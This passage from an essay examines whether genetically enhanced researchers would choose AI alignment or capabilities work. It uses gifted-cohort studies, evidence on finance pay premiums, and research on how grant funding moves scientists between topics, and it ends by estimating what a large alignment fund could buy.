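A method that raised only intelligence might not produce people who want to work 57 hours a week on one problem, and that would affect how much each enhanced researcher achieved. It doesn't help much in predicting which side of AI they would join, because ambition and long hours are useful on both sides, and only two of the 152 leaders had their graduate degree in computer science.

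### Why some gifted students left science

About 20 percent of the 1,110 aspiring scientists and mathematicians in Webb and colleagues' study took a degree in something else. Business and economics were the most common destinations. This looks at first like the pattern that critics of enhancement expect, but few of the students mentioned money. Eighty-six of them gave reasons for changing, and could give more than one:

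| Reason for leaving mathematics or science | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Interests had changed | 78% |
| Coursework or field was not as expected | 39% |
| Program was too difficult | 26% |
| Too many mathematics or science requirements | 16% |
| Limited career opportunities or earnings | 13% |

People may prefer to say that their interests changed than that they wanted more money or were struggling, and 86 is well under half of those who left. Their later earnings fit what they said, though. At 33, men who had left reported an average income of $76,000, compared with $77,000 for men who had stayed. Women who had left earned slightly less than women who had stayed, but the difference could easily be due to chance. By then 17 percent of those who had left had returned to a technical or medical job, and 26 percent of those who had finished a science degree were working outside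 science.

Webb and colleagues also looked for high school predictors of who would leave. The number of advanced mathematics and science courses a student took was the best, explaining 6.6 percent of the variance. A student's favorite course added 1.8 percent, social values 1.6 percent, and SAT scores together about 1 percent. After these were included, sex added nothing. The students had all scored high in mathematics and declared a scientific major, so differences in ability and interest could explain less than they would in an unselected group.

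Students with stronger social values, meaning those who put more weight on altruism, were somewhat more likely to leave mathematics and science. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation for men, and smaller and not quite statistically significant for women. This is awkward for the enhancement proposal because, if it holds in an enhanced cohort, the people left in technical fields would be slightly less altruistic than the cohort as a whole, and both alignment and capabilities must recruit mostly from them. The effect is weak, though, and a technical job with a clear humanitarian purpose might have kept some of these students.

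### What they said they valued at 50

SMPY's age-50 survey covered life goals. Profoundly gifted men, like men in the other cohorts, placed more importance than women did on earning a high income and on making an impact. Men and women did not differ significantly in how much they wanted to improve the human condition. The published results mostly give the gap between the sexes, which doesn't show whether a typical participant valued income more than improving the human condition. Knowing that would help predict a choice between a hedge fund and an alignment nonprofit.

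Asked an open-ended question about what made life worth living, 68 percent of profoundly gifted men and 75 percent of profoundly gifted women mentioned family, while 18 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women mentioned work. Asked another about what mattered most for fulfillment, nearly half of each sex named family and about a fifth named work. It isn't clear how these priorities would affect an enhanced researcher's choice of job. Someone who puts family first might take the highest salary on offer, or might refuse to move to San Francisco for it.

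Besides answering questions, participants made one real choice. Those who finished the survey could take a $20 gift card or give the $20 to a scholarship fund, and about 70 percent gave it away. For the median man in the profoundly gifted cohort, $20 was about fifteen minutes' pay. The fund sent talented children from poor families to a summer program at Vanderbilt, so participants had a personal connection to the cause, having been talented children themselves. The choice shows that most of them will give up a trivial sum for something they like, but not whether they would give up $200,000 a year.

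### Raising mathematics alone, or everything together

If tilt affects careers, it matters which abilities an enhancement method raises. Benson-Tilsen estimates that strong germline methods would produce a gain of 3.3 standard deviations. If otherwise average people gained that much in mathematical ability alone, the gap between each person's mathematical and verbal scores would shift by 3.3 standard deviations in favor of mathematics, whereas raising both abilities equally would leave the gap unchanged. For comparison, if the two abilities have a correlation of 0.6 before the boost, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.6), or about 0.9.

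In the table, a person is tilted if their two scores differ by at least one standard deviation. The last column assumes that 70 percent of people tilted toward mathematics, 40 percent of balanced people, and 15 percent of people tilted toward verbal ability enter a technical field. These rates are invented for illustration, and only their order comes from the research.

| What the method raises | Tilted to mathematics | Balanced | Tilted to verbal | Enter a technical field |
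|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both abilities by 3.3 SDs | 130 | 740 | 130 | 410 |
| Mathematics by 3.3, verbal by half as much | 770 | 230 | 1 or 2 | 630 |
| Mathematics alone by 3.3 | 995 | 5 | 0 | 700 |

The middle row is probably more realistic than the last. A general ability underlies all the specific ones, so a method aimed at mathematical ability would likely improve verbal reasoning somewhat too.

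Raising mathematical ability alone produces about 70 percent more technical workers in this example, but it probably wouldn't help alignment. If the same fraction of technical people chose alignment as before, capabilities research would grow in proportion and the balance between the two would stay the same. The balance could also shift against alignment. Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest problems in alignment are philosophical, and philosophy draws on verbal reasoning. People in the last row would have extraordinary mathematical ability but, on average, ordinary verbal ability. This combination is very rare in SMPY, where even the lopsided mathematicians were usually far above average verbally. Such people might be good at making training runs more efficient but struggle to work out what it means for a machine to have a goal. A program intended to help alignment should therefore raise all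 the abilities together, even though more of its people would then become lawyers and novelists.

### The interests alignment seems to need

Judging by the work itself, an alignment researcher needs strong theoretical interests and, in the more philosophical parts of the field, a willingness to work alone for long periods without knowing whether an idea is good. Capabilities research also suits people with theoretical interests, but it tends to give quicker feedback because a better training method produces a better score. This might attract people who score high on economic values in the questionnaire, since they dislike knowledge they cannot apply. Concern for others could instead draw people toward alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly want altruistic recruits.

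All of this is guesswork about profiles. No SMPY study has compared the values or interests of alignment and capabilities researchers. This would be easy to do, since a few hundred people at frontier labs and universities could fill in the Study of Values and a standard interest inventory in an afternoon. If the two groups differed as much as scientists and lawyers do, the results could help predict which enhanced teenagers were likely to join each group. If the groups looked alike, the choice would depend more on pay, friends, available jobs and beliefs about the danger of AI.

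The old questionnaires might miss the differences between people that affect whether they choose alignment. The social scale measures love of other people, but someone who scores low on it could still be convinced that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, which is a fairly good reason to work on alignment whatever their temperament.

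## How far high pay draws able graduates into finance and technology

Childhood ability and values explain only a small part of which careers gifted people choose, and pay may explain some of the rest. Studies of graduates from elite universities suggest that high pay draws able people into finance. However, most of these extra recruits seem to be people who would otherwise have entered law, medicine or consulting, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the science students with the best grades were the least likely to go into finance.

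### The Roy model

Economists usually start from a model that A. D. Roy published in 1951. In the model, what people could earn in each sector depends on how good they are at its work, and they take the job that pays them most. A sector can therefore attract the most able people even if its average salary is unremarkable, so long as its pay rises steeply with ability.

The table shows an invented example in which a single ability is useful in both finance and research. Pay is in thousands of dollars a year, and it rises by 40 percent in finance and 10 percent in research for each standard deviation of ability.

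| SDs above the average graduate | Finance pay | Research pay | Research pay plus a fixed 50 | Research pay plus 40 per SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 1 | 112 | 110 | 160 | 150 |
| 2 | 157 | 121 | 171 | 201 |
| 3 | 220 | 133 | 183 | 253 |
| 4 | 307 | 146 | 196 | 306 |

In the extreme version of the career objection, people choose jobs on pay alone, so everyone more than about 0.9 SDs above the average goes into finance, and research loses all of its best people.

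The fourth column adds $50,000 a year to research pay, on the assumption that people like research enough to give up that much for it. Economists call such a sum a compensating differential, meaning pay that workers give up for a pleasant feature of a job or demand for an unpleasant one. Everyone up to about 2.3 SDs now chooses research, but people above that still choose finance, because finance pay compounds with ability while the $50,000 is fixed. The last column assumes instead that the liking for research grows by $40,000 per SD of ability, and everyone up to about 4 SDs then chooses research. At 7 SDs the same formulas would put finance far ahead again, at $843,000 against $475,000, but only because the example assumes that finance pay keeps compounding, and nobody knows what a bank would pay such a person.

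The example also assumes that both sectors reward the same ability. If they don't, a person could be 3 SDs above average at research and only average at finance. That person would earn $133,000 in research and $80,000 in a bank, so the higher pay would keep them in research.

### How steeply finance pays for talent

The selectivity of a French engineering school is an unusually good measure of its students' ability, because most of them spend two years preparing for a national exam with more than 80 hours of tests, and the schools admit them by rank. In a draft of *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, Célérier and Vallée (2015) sorted the schools into ten levels of selectivity and analyzed nearly 200,000 salary reports from their graduates between 1983 and 2011. Each step up in selectivity was associated with 6.3 percent more pay in finance, but only 1.9 percent more in the rest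 of the economy.

Engineers in finance earned 25 percent more on average than similar engineers elsewhere, and the premium rose with talent. It was about 2 percent for graduates of the least selective schools, which could easily be due to chance, while the estimates imply a premium of about 50 percent for graduates of the École Polytechnique, the most selective school. Célérier and Vallée also found this pattern among graduates of the same school when they used a young age at graduation as the sign of talent.

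Célérier and Vallée's explanation is that skill in finance scales. A fund manager with slightly better judgment can apply it to $10 billion almost as easily as to $10 million, while the size of the plant limits what a better chemical engineer can add. In the published version of their study (2019), they report that the size of a person's projects depends more on talent in finance than in other industries. A researcher who makes large AI training runs cheaper is in much the same position as the fund manager.

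So finance has the kind of pay that should attract the most talented people under the Roy model, but only about 2 percent of the French engineers worked in it. Banks have a limited number of jobs, and many engineers presumably prefer engineering. The study measures what finance offers talented people much better than how many of them take jobs there.

Swedish records are more useful on that point because they include test scores for the people who entered each industry. If high pay attracted talent as the simple model predicts, finance should have hired more talented people as its salaries soared. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg found no sign of this in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, either on average or among the most talented. They conclude that changes in talent can't account for the surge in finance pay, which is hard to reconcile with the French results. The Swedish finding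 matters more for the career objection because it concerns who went into finance.

### Where the extra bankers came from

Finance drew a growing share of graduates from the most selective American universities. For *Transitions*, Goldin and Katz (2008) surveyed Harvard students from the classes of around 1970, 1980 and 1990 and received about 6,500 usable responses. Fifteen years after graduation, 5 percent of the men in the oldest group worked in finance, compared with 15 percent in the youngest. In 2005, finance workers earned nearly three times as much as classmates with similar grades, degrees and working hours. People with PhDs earned about 20 percent less than similar classmates who had no graduate degree.

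Despite the threefold rise in finance, the share of men who earned a doctorate was 18 percent in both the oldest and youngest groups. Goldin and Katz found that the growth in business careers came largely out of law and medicine, whose combined share fell from 39 to 30 percent. Some of the men with doctorates may have gone into finance themselves, and the mix of doctoral subjects could have changed.

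Graduates who go into banking may simply like it, so it helps to study changes in the pull of finance that have nothing to do with the graduates themselves. Oyer (2008), in *The Making of an Investment Banker*, used changes in the stock market, because banks hire more people when share prices are rising and students can't know when they enroll what the market will do over the next two years. Among Stanford business graduates from the classes of 1960 to 1995, about 14 percent went straight into investment banking, which Oyer defined to include money management and venture capital. When share prices rose by 20 percentage points more during one class's time in school than during another's, members of the first class were about 2 percentage points more likely to go straight into investment banking. The 1987 crash had a larger effect. According to *Are Wall Street Careers Just the Luck of the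 Draw?*, Stanford GSB's summary of the study, 26 percent of the class that graduated two years before the crash became investment bankers, compared with 17 percent of the class that graduated two years after it.

These accidents of timing had lasting effects. Oyer estimates that taking a first job in banking raised a graduate's chance of working there in any later year by about 74 percentage points. The estimate uses merger activity, trading volume and volatility to predict who got a first job in banking. When share prices were the only predictor, the estimate was 28 points and might have been due to chance. Oyer found some evidence that the people whom a rising market drew into banking would otherwise have become consultants or founded companies, rather than started physics PhDs.

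Enhanced children born within a few years of each other would graduate at around the same time. If Oyer is right about first jobs, a hiring boom or slump in those years could shape much of the cohort's work for decades. A funder who wanted them in alignment would then do best to make offers before they started work elsewhere.

Oyer also doubts that banking is as attractive as its salaries suggest. Stanford graduates with six to ten years' experience reported earning about $15,800 a week in investment banking and $4,300 in ordinary jobs. Oyer calculates that if each extra hour of work is more unpleasant than the last, a 77-hour week in banking could be no better than a 40-hour week in an ordinary job. Under a slightly different assumption, the banking week would have to reach 95 hours, which few people can keep up, so long hours probably explain only part of the pay gap. Célérier and Vallée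 tested the same explanation on their French engineers and rejected it. Oyer had no measure of ability as fine as theirs, so the French result is the better guide to what banks would offer exceptionally able people.

### Which science students chose Wall Street

*Innovating in Science and Engineering or "Cashing In" on Wall Street?* (Shu, 2016) studies MIT students who majored in science or engineering and who, unlike business students, had not already decided against a career in science. The table shows where the classes of 2006 to 2008 went straight after college, just before the financial crisis. The last column compares students whose grades differed by one standard deviation but who were otherwise similar.

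| First destination | Share of graduates | Change in share with higher grades |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate program in science or engineering | 46.4% | up 19.7 points |
| Job in a science or engineering industry | 19.0% | down 7.6 points |
| Finance | 8.8% | down 3.9 points |

Most of the others went into consulting, law, medicine or other fields. Shu also cites figures showing that before the crisis, finance took 20 to 30 percent of graduates from universities such as MIT, Harvard, Yale and Princeton. Those figures excluded graduates who went straight to graduate school, the most common choice among science students at MIT. Finance was still the most popular single industry, taking one and a half times as many graduates as computing, which took 5.8 percent.

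Shu found that students with higher grades went on to produce more patents (40 percent more for each standard deviation in grades) and were less likely to enter finance. This was as true of trading and quantitative analysis as of ordinary banking jobs. If finance rewarded scientific talent more than science did, the Roy model would predict the opposite, with the most inventive students choosing finance.

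College grades, however, reflect interest and effort as well as ability. When they arrived at MIT, the future financiers in mathematics and engineering had academic records only 0.17 standard deviations below those of students who later chose science. By senior year, the gap in grades was 0.63 standard deviations. About 60 percent of the financiers had joined a fraternity or sorority, compared with 37 percent of the scientists. Shu suggests that finance values general analytical and social skills more than deep knowledge of one subject, or that the most dedicated students preferred science. Under either explanation, the two groups differed more in commitment to a subject than in ability.

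The financial crisis steered some MIT students away from management and economics, but it hardly affected the strongest ones. The class of 2012 was in its first year when Lehman Brothers failed. Its members were about 3 percentage points more likely than the class of 2008 to major in science or engineering, and less likely by about the same amount to major in management or economics. Those who switched had entered with weaker records than their classmates. Most of the strongest students were presumably going to study science anyway.

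Shu also studied students above the typical MIT level, using results from the Putnam Competition, a six-hour mathematics exam that several thousand North American undergraduates take each year. Among 462 people who placed in about the top 100 between 1994 and 2014, 75 percent went straight to graduate school in science or engineering and 8 percent took a first job in finance. The top five scorers each year, called Putnam Fellows, were 9.5 percentage points less likely than the others to start in finance and 20 points more likely to be in long-term research, after Shu adjusted for university and year. Shu traced these careers through online profiles and personal websites, so the data may have missed people at secretive trading firms.

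Top scorers from Harvard were 14 percentage points more likely to start in finance than otherwise similar scorers from most other universities. Those from MIT, Stanford and Princeton were not clearly more or less likely to do so. Since all of them were excellent mathematicians, the difference probably has more to do with friends, recruiters and the kind of student Harvard admits than with mathematical ability. An enhanced cohort's career choices could also depend on where its members studied.

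### Scientists who accept less pay

The MIT and Putnam results suggest that many able people will give up money for science, but they don't show how much. Comparing the salaries of different scientists doesn't work, because companies that let their staff publish may also hire the best people, whom any employer would pay well. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 1999; final version 2004) avoids this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, using biologists who were finishing their postdoctoral training. When a biologist had several offers, the ones that gave them more freedom to publish and follow their own research ideas came with lower pay.

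Myers's lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024) set out the model behind the comparison. A scientist of ability γ earns a wage of γ at a company that does not allow open science, and γ(1 + φβ − α) at one that does. Here α is how much the scientist values science, β is how much extra revenue science brings the company, and φ is the scientist's share of that revenue. If α is 0.3, β is 0.4 and φ is 0.5, the wage is 10 percent lower at the company with open science. A scientist worth $100,000 gives up $10,000, and one worth $300,000 gives up $30,000. The model therefore assumes that abler scientists give up more dollars for science, much like the last column of the earlier salary table. Stern's result fits this assumption but doesn't prove it.

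Later work found that scientists differ a great deal in how they weigh pay against other parts of a job. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about jobs that allowed publishing and better-paid jobs that didn't. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but as the title suggests, others would not take a pay cut to keep it. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) had found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about science for its own sake, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who preferred universities.

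A taste for science gives people a good reason to turn down Wall Street, but a much weaker reason to turn down capabilities research, which is also science. A frontier lab can offer hard technical problems, brilliant colleagues, high pay and far more computing power than a university. To turn down a capabilities job for alignment work, a person would have to find alignment's questions more interesting or think the work more important. Stern's biologists were choosing between jobs in the same science, so the pay cuts they accepted don't show how much anyone would give up to work on one topic rather than another.

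### Technology as a rival to finance

Technology has become a stronger competitor to finance since these graduates made their choices. *Careers in Finance*, a study of pay over whole careers, found that asset management and investment banking still pay a sizable premium after allowing for risk, but that the premium has shrunk for newer generations, particularly relative to high technology. New workers treat the two industries as substitutes and respond to which pays better.

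This is bad news for the enhancement proposal, because someone who leaves a hedge fund for an AI company may become a capabilities researcher. An enhanced cohort that moved from banks to frontier labs would be considerably more dangerous than one that stayed in banks.

First jobs can also understate how many scientists eventually move into finance. Only 1.4 percent of MIT's physics majors started in finance, but Shu found 9.5 percent of them there some years later. Marin and Vona (2022), in *Finance and the Reallocation of Scientific, Engineering and Mathematical Talent*, report that the movement of technically trained people into finance is stronger among experienced workers than among new ones, and that the rewards are highest for those with postgraduate degrees. However, about 89 percent of the MIT students who began a graduate program in science or engineering were still in those fields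 in 2014, at least six years after college. Shu's definition of those fields includes software companies, so some of those who stayed may have been building AI.

### Very high ability and family money

Of the people in these studies, the Putnam Fellows are the most similar to those whom enhancement advocates want, and money seems to have attracted them less than it attracted slightly weaker mathematicians. But the sample excludes people with the same ability and no special love of mathematics, because the Fellows had all chosen to spend a Saturday in December on mathematics problems, and many had been solving such problems since childhood.

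The steep rise in pay with talent in France also doesn't show what would happen at 7 SDs. A single trader far better than every rival might make a fortune, but a thousand such traders would compete with one another for the same profits. A large enhanced cohort could push down its own members' finance salaries. Each member's usefulness to an AI company might fall more slowly as the cohort grows, since researchers can work on different parts of a problem without taking money from each other.

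Family wealth could make high salaries less tempting. Early users of enhancement may well be rich, and their children could afford to take an interesting job at half the pay. The limited evidence from MIT doesn't support this. Students who went into finance had received about $12,100 in financial aid in their senior year, compared with about $13,400 for those who went into science, so the finance group probably came from slightly richer families. But the difference is small, and the amount of aid doesn't show whether a family is comfortably off or has $100 million. Rich parents may also pass on expensive tastes or contacts at a bank, which could draw their children toward finance.

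Wealthy funders could act more directly, by paying alignment researchers enough to close the gap. In the invented example, a person at 3 SDs who values research at a fixed $50,000 a year would need just under $40,000 extra to stay in it, and a person at 4 SDs would need about $110,000. Keeping 20 people at 4 SDs in research would cost about $2.2 million a year, which a single rich donor could afford. The cost would rise quickly if the competing employer were a frontier lab, which could raise its own offer in reply.

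## Whether researchers follow research funding

Funders can also attract researchers by paying for the research itself, such as equipment, assistants and computing time. Established scientists respond to such offers, but a funder must pay a great deal to move them even slightly away from their current topic. Enhanced researchers would be entrants, people choosing their first field, so they would have no old topic to give up. There is less evidence on entrants. It suggests that a funding boom brings more of them into a field, though it doesn't guarantee them a career there.

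### The price of a small change of topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, runs large open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a topic the agency has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate switching costs, or what it takes to move a researcher to a different topic.

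Suppose an application to an open competition brings in $80,000 on average, counting failures as zero, and an application to a targeted call brings in $100,000. If scientists could change topic with no expense, effort or loss of enjoyment, more of them would apply to the targeted call until its average also fell to $80,000. If the gap persists, the extra equipment, effort or lost enjoyment of entering the targeted call must be equivalent to about $20,000 for them. In actual grant data, Myers found that targeted grants were about 9 percent larger in their first year than open grants in the same research area and year. Among grants to the same scientist, the gap was about 22 percent.

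Myers also needed to know how far each scientist would have to move, and used an algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. It compares the text of a call with the scientist's earlier publications and scores any two documents a and b as

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(a) × w(b), where w = λ × √(1/f)

The sum runs over all topics the documents might contain. λ reflects how often a topic comes up in the document, and f is how common it is across all documents. Suppose that "virus" occurs in 1 document in 100 and "Zika" in 1 in 10,000, and that λ is always 1. Then a shared mention of viruses adds 100 to the score, and a shared mention of Zika adds 10,000. Two Zika specialists therefore count as much closer than two people who have only viruses in common.

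Myers modeled who applies for funding using 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. In the model, a scientist's chance of applying depends on how similar the call is to their past work, how much money it offers in total (the purse), how many rivals they expect, and other features of the call. To estimate how many rivals a scientist expected, Myers predicted everyone else's chance of applying from the purse, the similarity and the other features, then added up those predictions. Myers did not use the actual number of rivals because some calls attract many applicants for reasons missing from the data, which would make competition seem to encourage applications.

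The table shows how many more scientists per 10,000 apply when the purse or the similarity rises by one standard deviation. On average, only 5.5 in 10,000 apply to a given call.

| Change | Ignoring expected rivals | Allowing for expected rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Purse larger by one SD | 2.4 more | 4.1 more |
| Call closer to past work by one SD | 16.2 more | 17.5 more |

Myers tried several other ways of measuring similarity, and in each case similarity mattered three to nine times as much as the amount of funding on offer. The effect of similarity is concentrated among scientists already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

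According to the study's appendix, moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, put the figure at an extra $1 million a year.

One SD is a small move. In the appendix's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and an average one would be testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. An outsider would barely notice the difference between these two projects, but Myers estimates that the scientist would need four times the funding to be as willing to do the average one as the very similar one.

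Still, Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. According to the earlier draft, the costs and benefits of targeted and open research were about equal.

### What the estimate implies for alignment

These results are discouraging for a funder who hopes to move today's capabilities researchers into alignment. But the same reluctance to change topics would help alignment keep its own researchers. Moving someone with ten years of alignment papers, students and collaborators to capabilities would be expensive, although a frontier lab could offer a higher salary as well as research money. An enhanced person's first topic could therefore matter for decades, much as a first job did for Oyer's bankers.

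Getting researchers to change topics could well take less money in AI than in medicine. A single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and a virologist who changes topics may have little use for the old equipment. An AI researcher can use the same computers to make a model more capable and to test whether it deceives people. These two projects also share much of their technical vocabulary, so an algorithm like Myers's would probably place them fairly close together, and the philosophical parts of alignment much further away. Funding would then draw researchers most easily into experimental alignment work, which is also the kind of alignment work most likely to make AI systems more capable.

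Part of the NIH price may also have compensated scientists for working on topics they disliked. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls for areas where the agency has no active grants. If scientists had been avoiding those areas for good reasons, the estimates overstate the cost of distance alone. Alignment might also cost more if researchers find it vague or hard to publish, but many of them now regard it as important, which could lower the cost.

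A large amount of funding can also attract researchers who barely change what they do. If most applicants already work close to the topic, some will describe their existing projects to match the call for proposals. A capabilities researcher who makes models follow instructions more accurately could honestly call this alignment work and continue it unchanged. The funder would count a new alignment researcher, but the balance between capabilities and alignment work would hardly have changed.

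### The output lost in a move

Researchers who change topic also tend to produce less influential work, at least for a while. A 2025 *Nature* study of this "pivot penalty" found that the impact of new papers and patents falls as researchers move further from their earlier work. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review, praised the data but suggested other possible explanations. For example, work in a new area may take longer to earn recognition, or journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also wanted more attention to the benefits of changing direction.

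Research on specialization gives an idea of the size of the loss. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares different periods in the same researcher's career. When researchers were one standard deviation more specialized, their papers received about 26 percent more citations. The advantage was smaller for more experienced researchers but never became a disadvantage. Citations are a poor measure of success in alignment, where a correct but unfashionable idea might matter most, but they influence who gets hired.

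The timing of a switch may matter too. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive tenth of scientists changed topics less often than scientists in general in the first 12 years of their careers, and more often later. This is only a correlation, and people who switch early may do so because their first topic is going badly. Still, it gives some reason to doubt some young researchers' plan to build a reputation in capabilities and then move to alignment. It also suggests that moves after a decade or more are common among successful scientists, so some of a cohort that started in the wrong field could still move to alignment.

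The NIH offers grants of about $40,000 to help scientists retrain. The Good Science Project considers these far too small to persuade established scientists, who often hold grants worth $1 million, to leave a field. It proposes larger grants, on the condition that recipients temporarily stop writing, reviewing or supervising grants in their old field. An alignment fund could similarly ask recipients to stop capabilities research for the length of the grant. Without such a condition, a professor could pay for one student's alignment project with the new money and use the savings to hire another student for capabilities research.

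### What professors would give up for research money

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, the economists Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at about 150 large American universities how a hypothetical grant, of randomly chosen size and length, would change their work. The professors chose from five options, which included taking more risks and pursuing projects less related to their current ones.

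Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on people without tenure. Larger grants made researchers more likely to expand their existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore less related work. All these effects were small. When Myers and Tham scaled them to the differences among real grants, about 15 to 30 percent in size or length, the share choosing a given option changed by only 1 or 2 percentage points. They conclude that the design of a grant mostly affects who applies. A professor who received $2 million with no conditions would probably spend most of it on more of the research they already do.

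Myers and Tham also estimated how researchers weigh a grant's size against its duration. They assumed that a grant of amount A and duration D has a value proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), and found that γ was about 0.8. Making a grant 1 percent larger therefore adds about four times as much value for a researcher as making it 1 percent longer. On average, researchers would give up about $50,000 of a grant to have one more year to spend the rest. An alignment fund therefore couldn't save much by offering smaller, longer grants, though these might attract the unusual people who want years to think.

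Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, later used the same survey to ask how much pay professors would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each dollar of funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

At that rate, a funder would have to spend $2 million a year on research money alone to make up for a salary gap of $200,000 a year, ten times the cost of paying the person directly. Computing also gives frontier labs an advantage. A lab that gave a researcher $5 million more in computing each year would be offering the equivalent of about $500,000 in salary, on top of its higher pay. The survey measured hypothetical choices by people who had already settled for a professor's pay, and the rate surely falls as budgets grow, so it is a rough upper estimate.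 Even so, it suggests that an alignment fund should put good salaries ahead of generous computing budgets.

Bertolotti and colleagues mainly wanted to use these answers to estimate productivity. In the simplest version of their method, a producer turns each unit of some input into α units of output and sells each for a price p. One more unit of input is then worth p × α, so dividing the most the producer would pay for it by p gives α. The full model also accounts for salary, leisure and the time researchers spend raising money. By this measure, researchers at the 90th percentile of a broad field are about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. In narrower fields, and with other differences held constant, the ratio is about 29.

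Bertolotti and colleagues treat these ratios as upper bounds. The ratios measure researchers' beliefs about their own productivity, and cannot separate talent from advantages built up over a career, such as a well-known laboratory. But even if the true ratio were only 5, a funder should care more about which people enter alignment than about how many do. This is the best argument for spending heavily on a few exceptional recruits, and it would be stronger for an enhanced cohort.

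### Whether money brings in newcomers

Myers's price cannot apply directly to a 22-year-old who has published nothing, because they have no past work from which to measure the distance to alignment. But students develop tastes and skills before graduate school, and a mathematics student may need to learn a good deal about machine learning to work on alignment.

The best-known test of what happens when a field's funding rises suddenly is the doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, when it grew by almost 15 percent a year. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025) found that the doubling increased both the demand for and the supply of postdocs, who are researchers with a doctorate in temporary posts, usually in somebody else's laboratory. So the money brought more junior people into medical research, but they found that it also worsened those researchers' employment conditions. After 2010, the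 number of postdocs was no longer linked to medical research funding.

*Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the doubling brought no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research and made some existing problems worse. The economist Adam Jaffe supports more research funding in general, but he argues in *Double research funding?* that the increase ended up hurting scientists. A laboratory head who wins a bigger grant can hire several junior researchers at once, and each of them will later want a laboratory. If the budget then stops growing, many of them won't get one.

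The doubling also doesn't show what the additional postdocs would have done without it. Some may have been biologists who would otherwise have left research or worked in another country. An alignment fund might similarly attract people who would have become mathematicians or software engineers, which would help the field without reducing capabilities research. Measuring how well money moves entrants between two neighboring topics would require following students who were undecided between them, and the NIH boom doesn't provide that comparison.

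Training also delays the effect of funding on the number of researchers. The National Academies' *Trends in Federal Support of Research and Graduate Education* (2001) argues that any effect of research funding on graduate enrollment should appear within a year or two. Doctorates in science and engineering then took about seven years on average, so additional graduates would appear eight or nine years after a funding increase. A cut can reduce the number of graduates sooner, because enrolled students may drop out or switch fields.

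Newcomers may also be less inclined than others to enter competitions on a set topic. In Myers's data, first-time investigators submitted 26 percent of the applications to open competitions but 20 percent of those to targeted calls. Even first-time NIH investigators are experienced scientists, usually well past their doctorate. The gap might mean only that the chosen topics suited established laboratories, but it suggests that fellowships and graduate places, which support people at the start of their careers, would reach enhanced researchers better than calls for project proposals.

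### What the American cuts did to young scientists' plans

In early 2025 the new US administration froze most federal grants for a time, canceled others and laid off staff at science agencies. That March, Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun and Daniela Scur asked 916 PhD students and postdocs in 770 biomedical laboratories about their plans, and about what their plans had been six months earlier. Kritika Agarwal, in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, reports the results:

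| Answer | Six months earlier | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied or neutral about having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

The fall in the top row amounts to about 200 of the 916 people. Asking people to remember their earlier plans can exaggerate a change, since someone who is angry now may remember being happier than they were. To check for this, the researchers used phone interviews they had done with a quarter of the respondents before the end of 2024. These people's recollections matched their earlier answers well enough for the researchers to trust the rest.

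These are intentions, and many of the respondents will have stayed where they were. But universities have already acted on the uncertainty, and Agarwal reports that doctoral admissions at major American research universities have fallen by 15 percent. The survey's designers point out that companies were expecting to hire many of the young scientists who give up on a university career, including machine-learning researchers. Cuts to public science could therefore unintentionally increase the supply of capabilities researchers.

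The change was much faster than the responses in Myers's study, but the two are hard to compare. Leaving academia is a different decision from changing topic within it, and people often react more strongly to the threat of losing an income than to the offer of a larger one. Reliable funding probably matters for an alignment fund, because a student choosing a field will want to know whether the money will still be there in seven years. A donor who doubles the budget one year and halves it the next could do more harm than one who gives a modest sum indefinitely.

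### What a large alignment fund could buy

The average NIH grant in Myers's comparison of open and targeted awards was worth about $400,000 in its first year. If AI researchers needed four times that, or $1.6 million, to move by one SD, a fund with $100 million a year could redirect about 60 established research groups, though an outsider might not notice the change in any one group. Larger moves would cost more, but nobody has measured how much more.

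If a graduate student costs $100,000 a year in stipend, fees and computing, the same money would pay for 1,000 students at a time. If a doctorate takes seven years, about 140 would graduate each year. This looks much better than 60 converted groups, if the funder can wait most of a decade and the students can find work in alignment afterward.

The NIH doubling shows how that can go wrong. If a quarter of the graduates wanted to lead research groups costing $400,000 a year each, ten years of graduates would need about $140 million a year, more than the whole fund. The funder would have to train fewer students, or persuade universities and companies to employ the rest. Any who couldn't find a post would have skills that frontier labs want, so the fund might end up paying to train capabilities researchers. A more cautious plan would train perhaps 300 students at a time for $30 million and spend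 the other $70 million on well-paid permanent posts.

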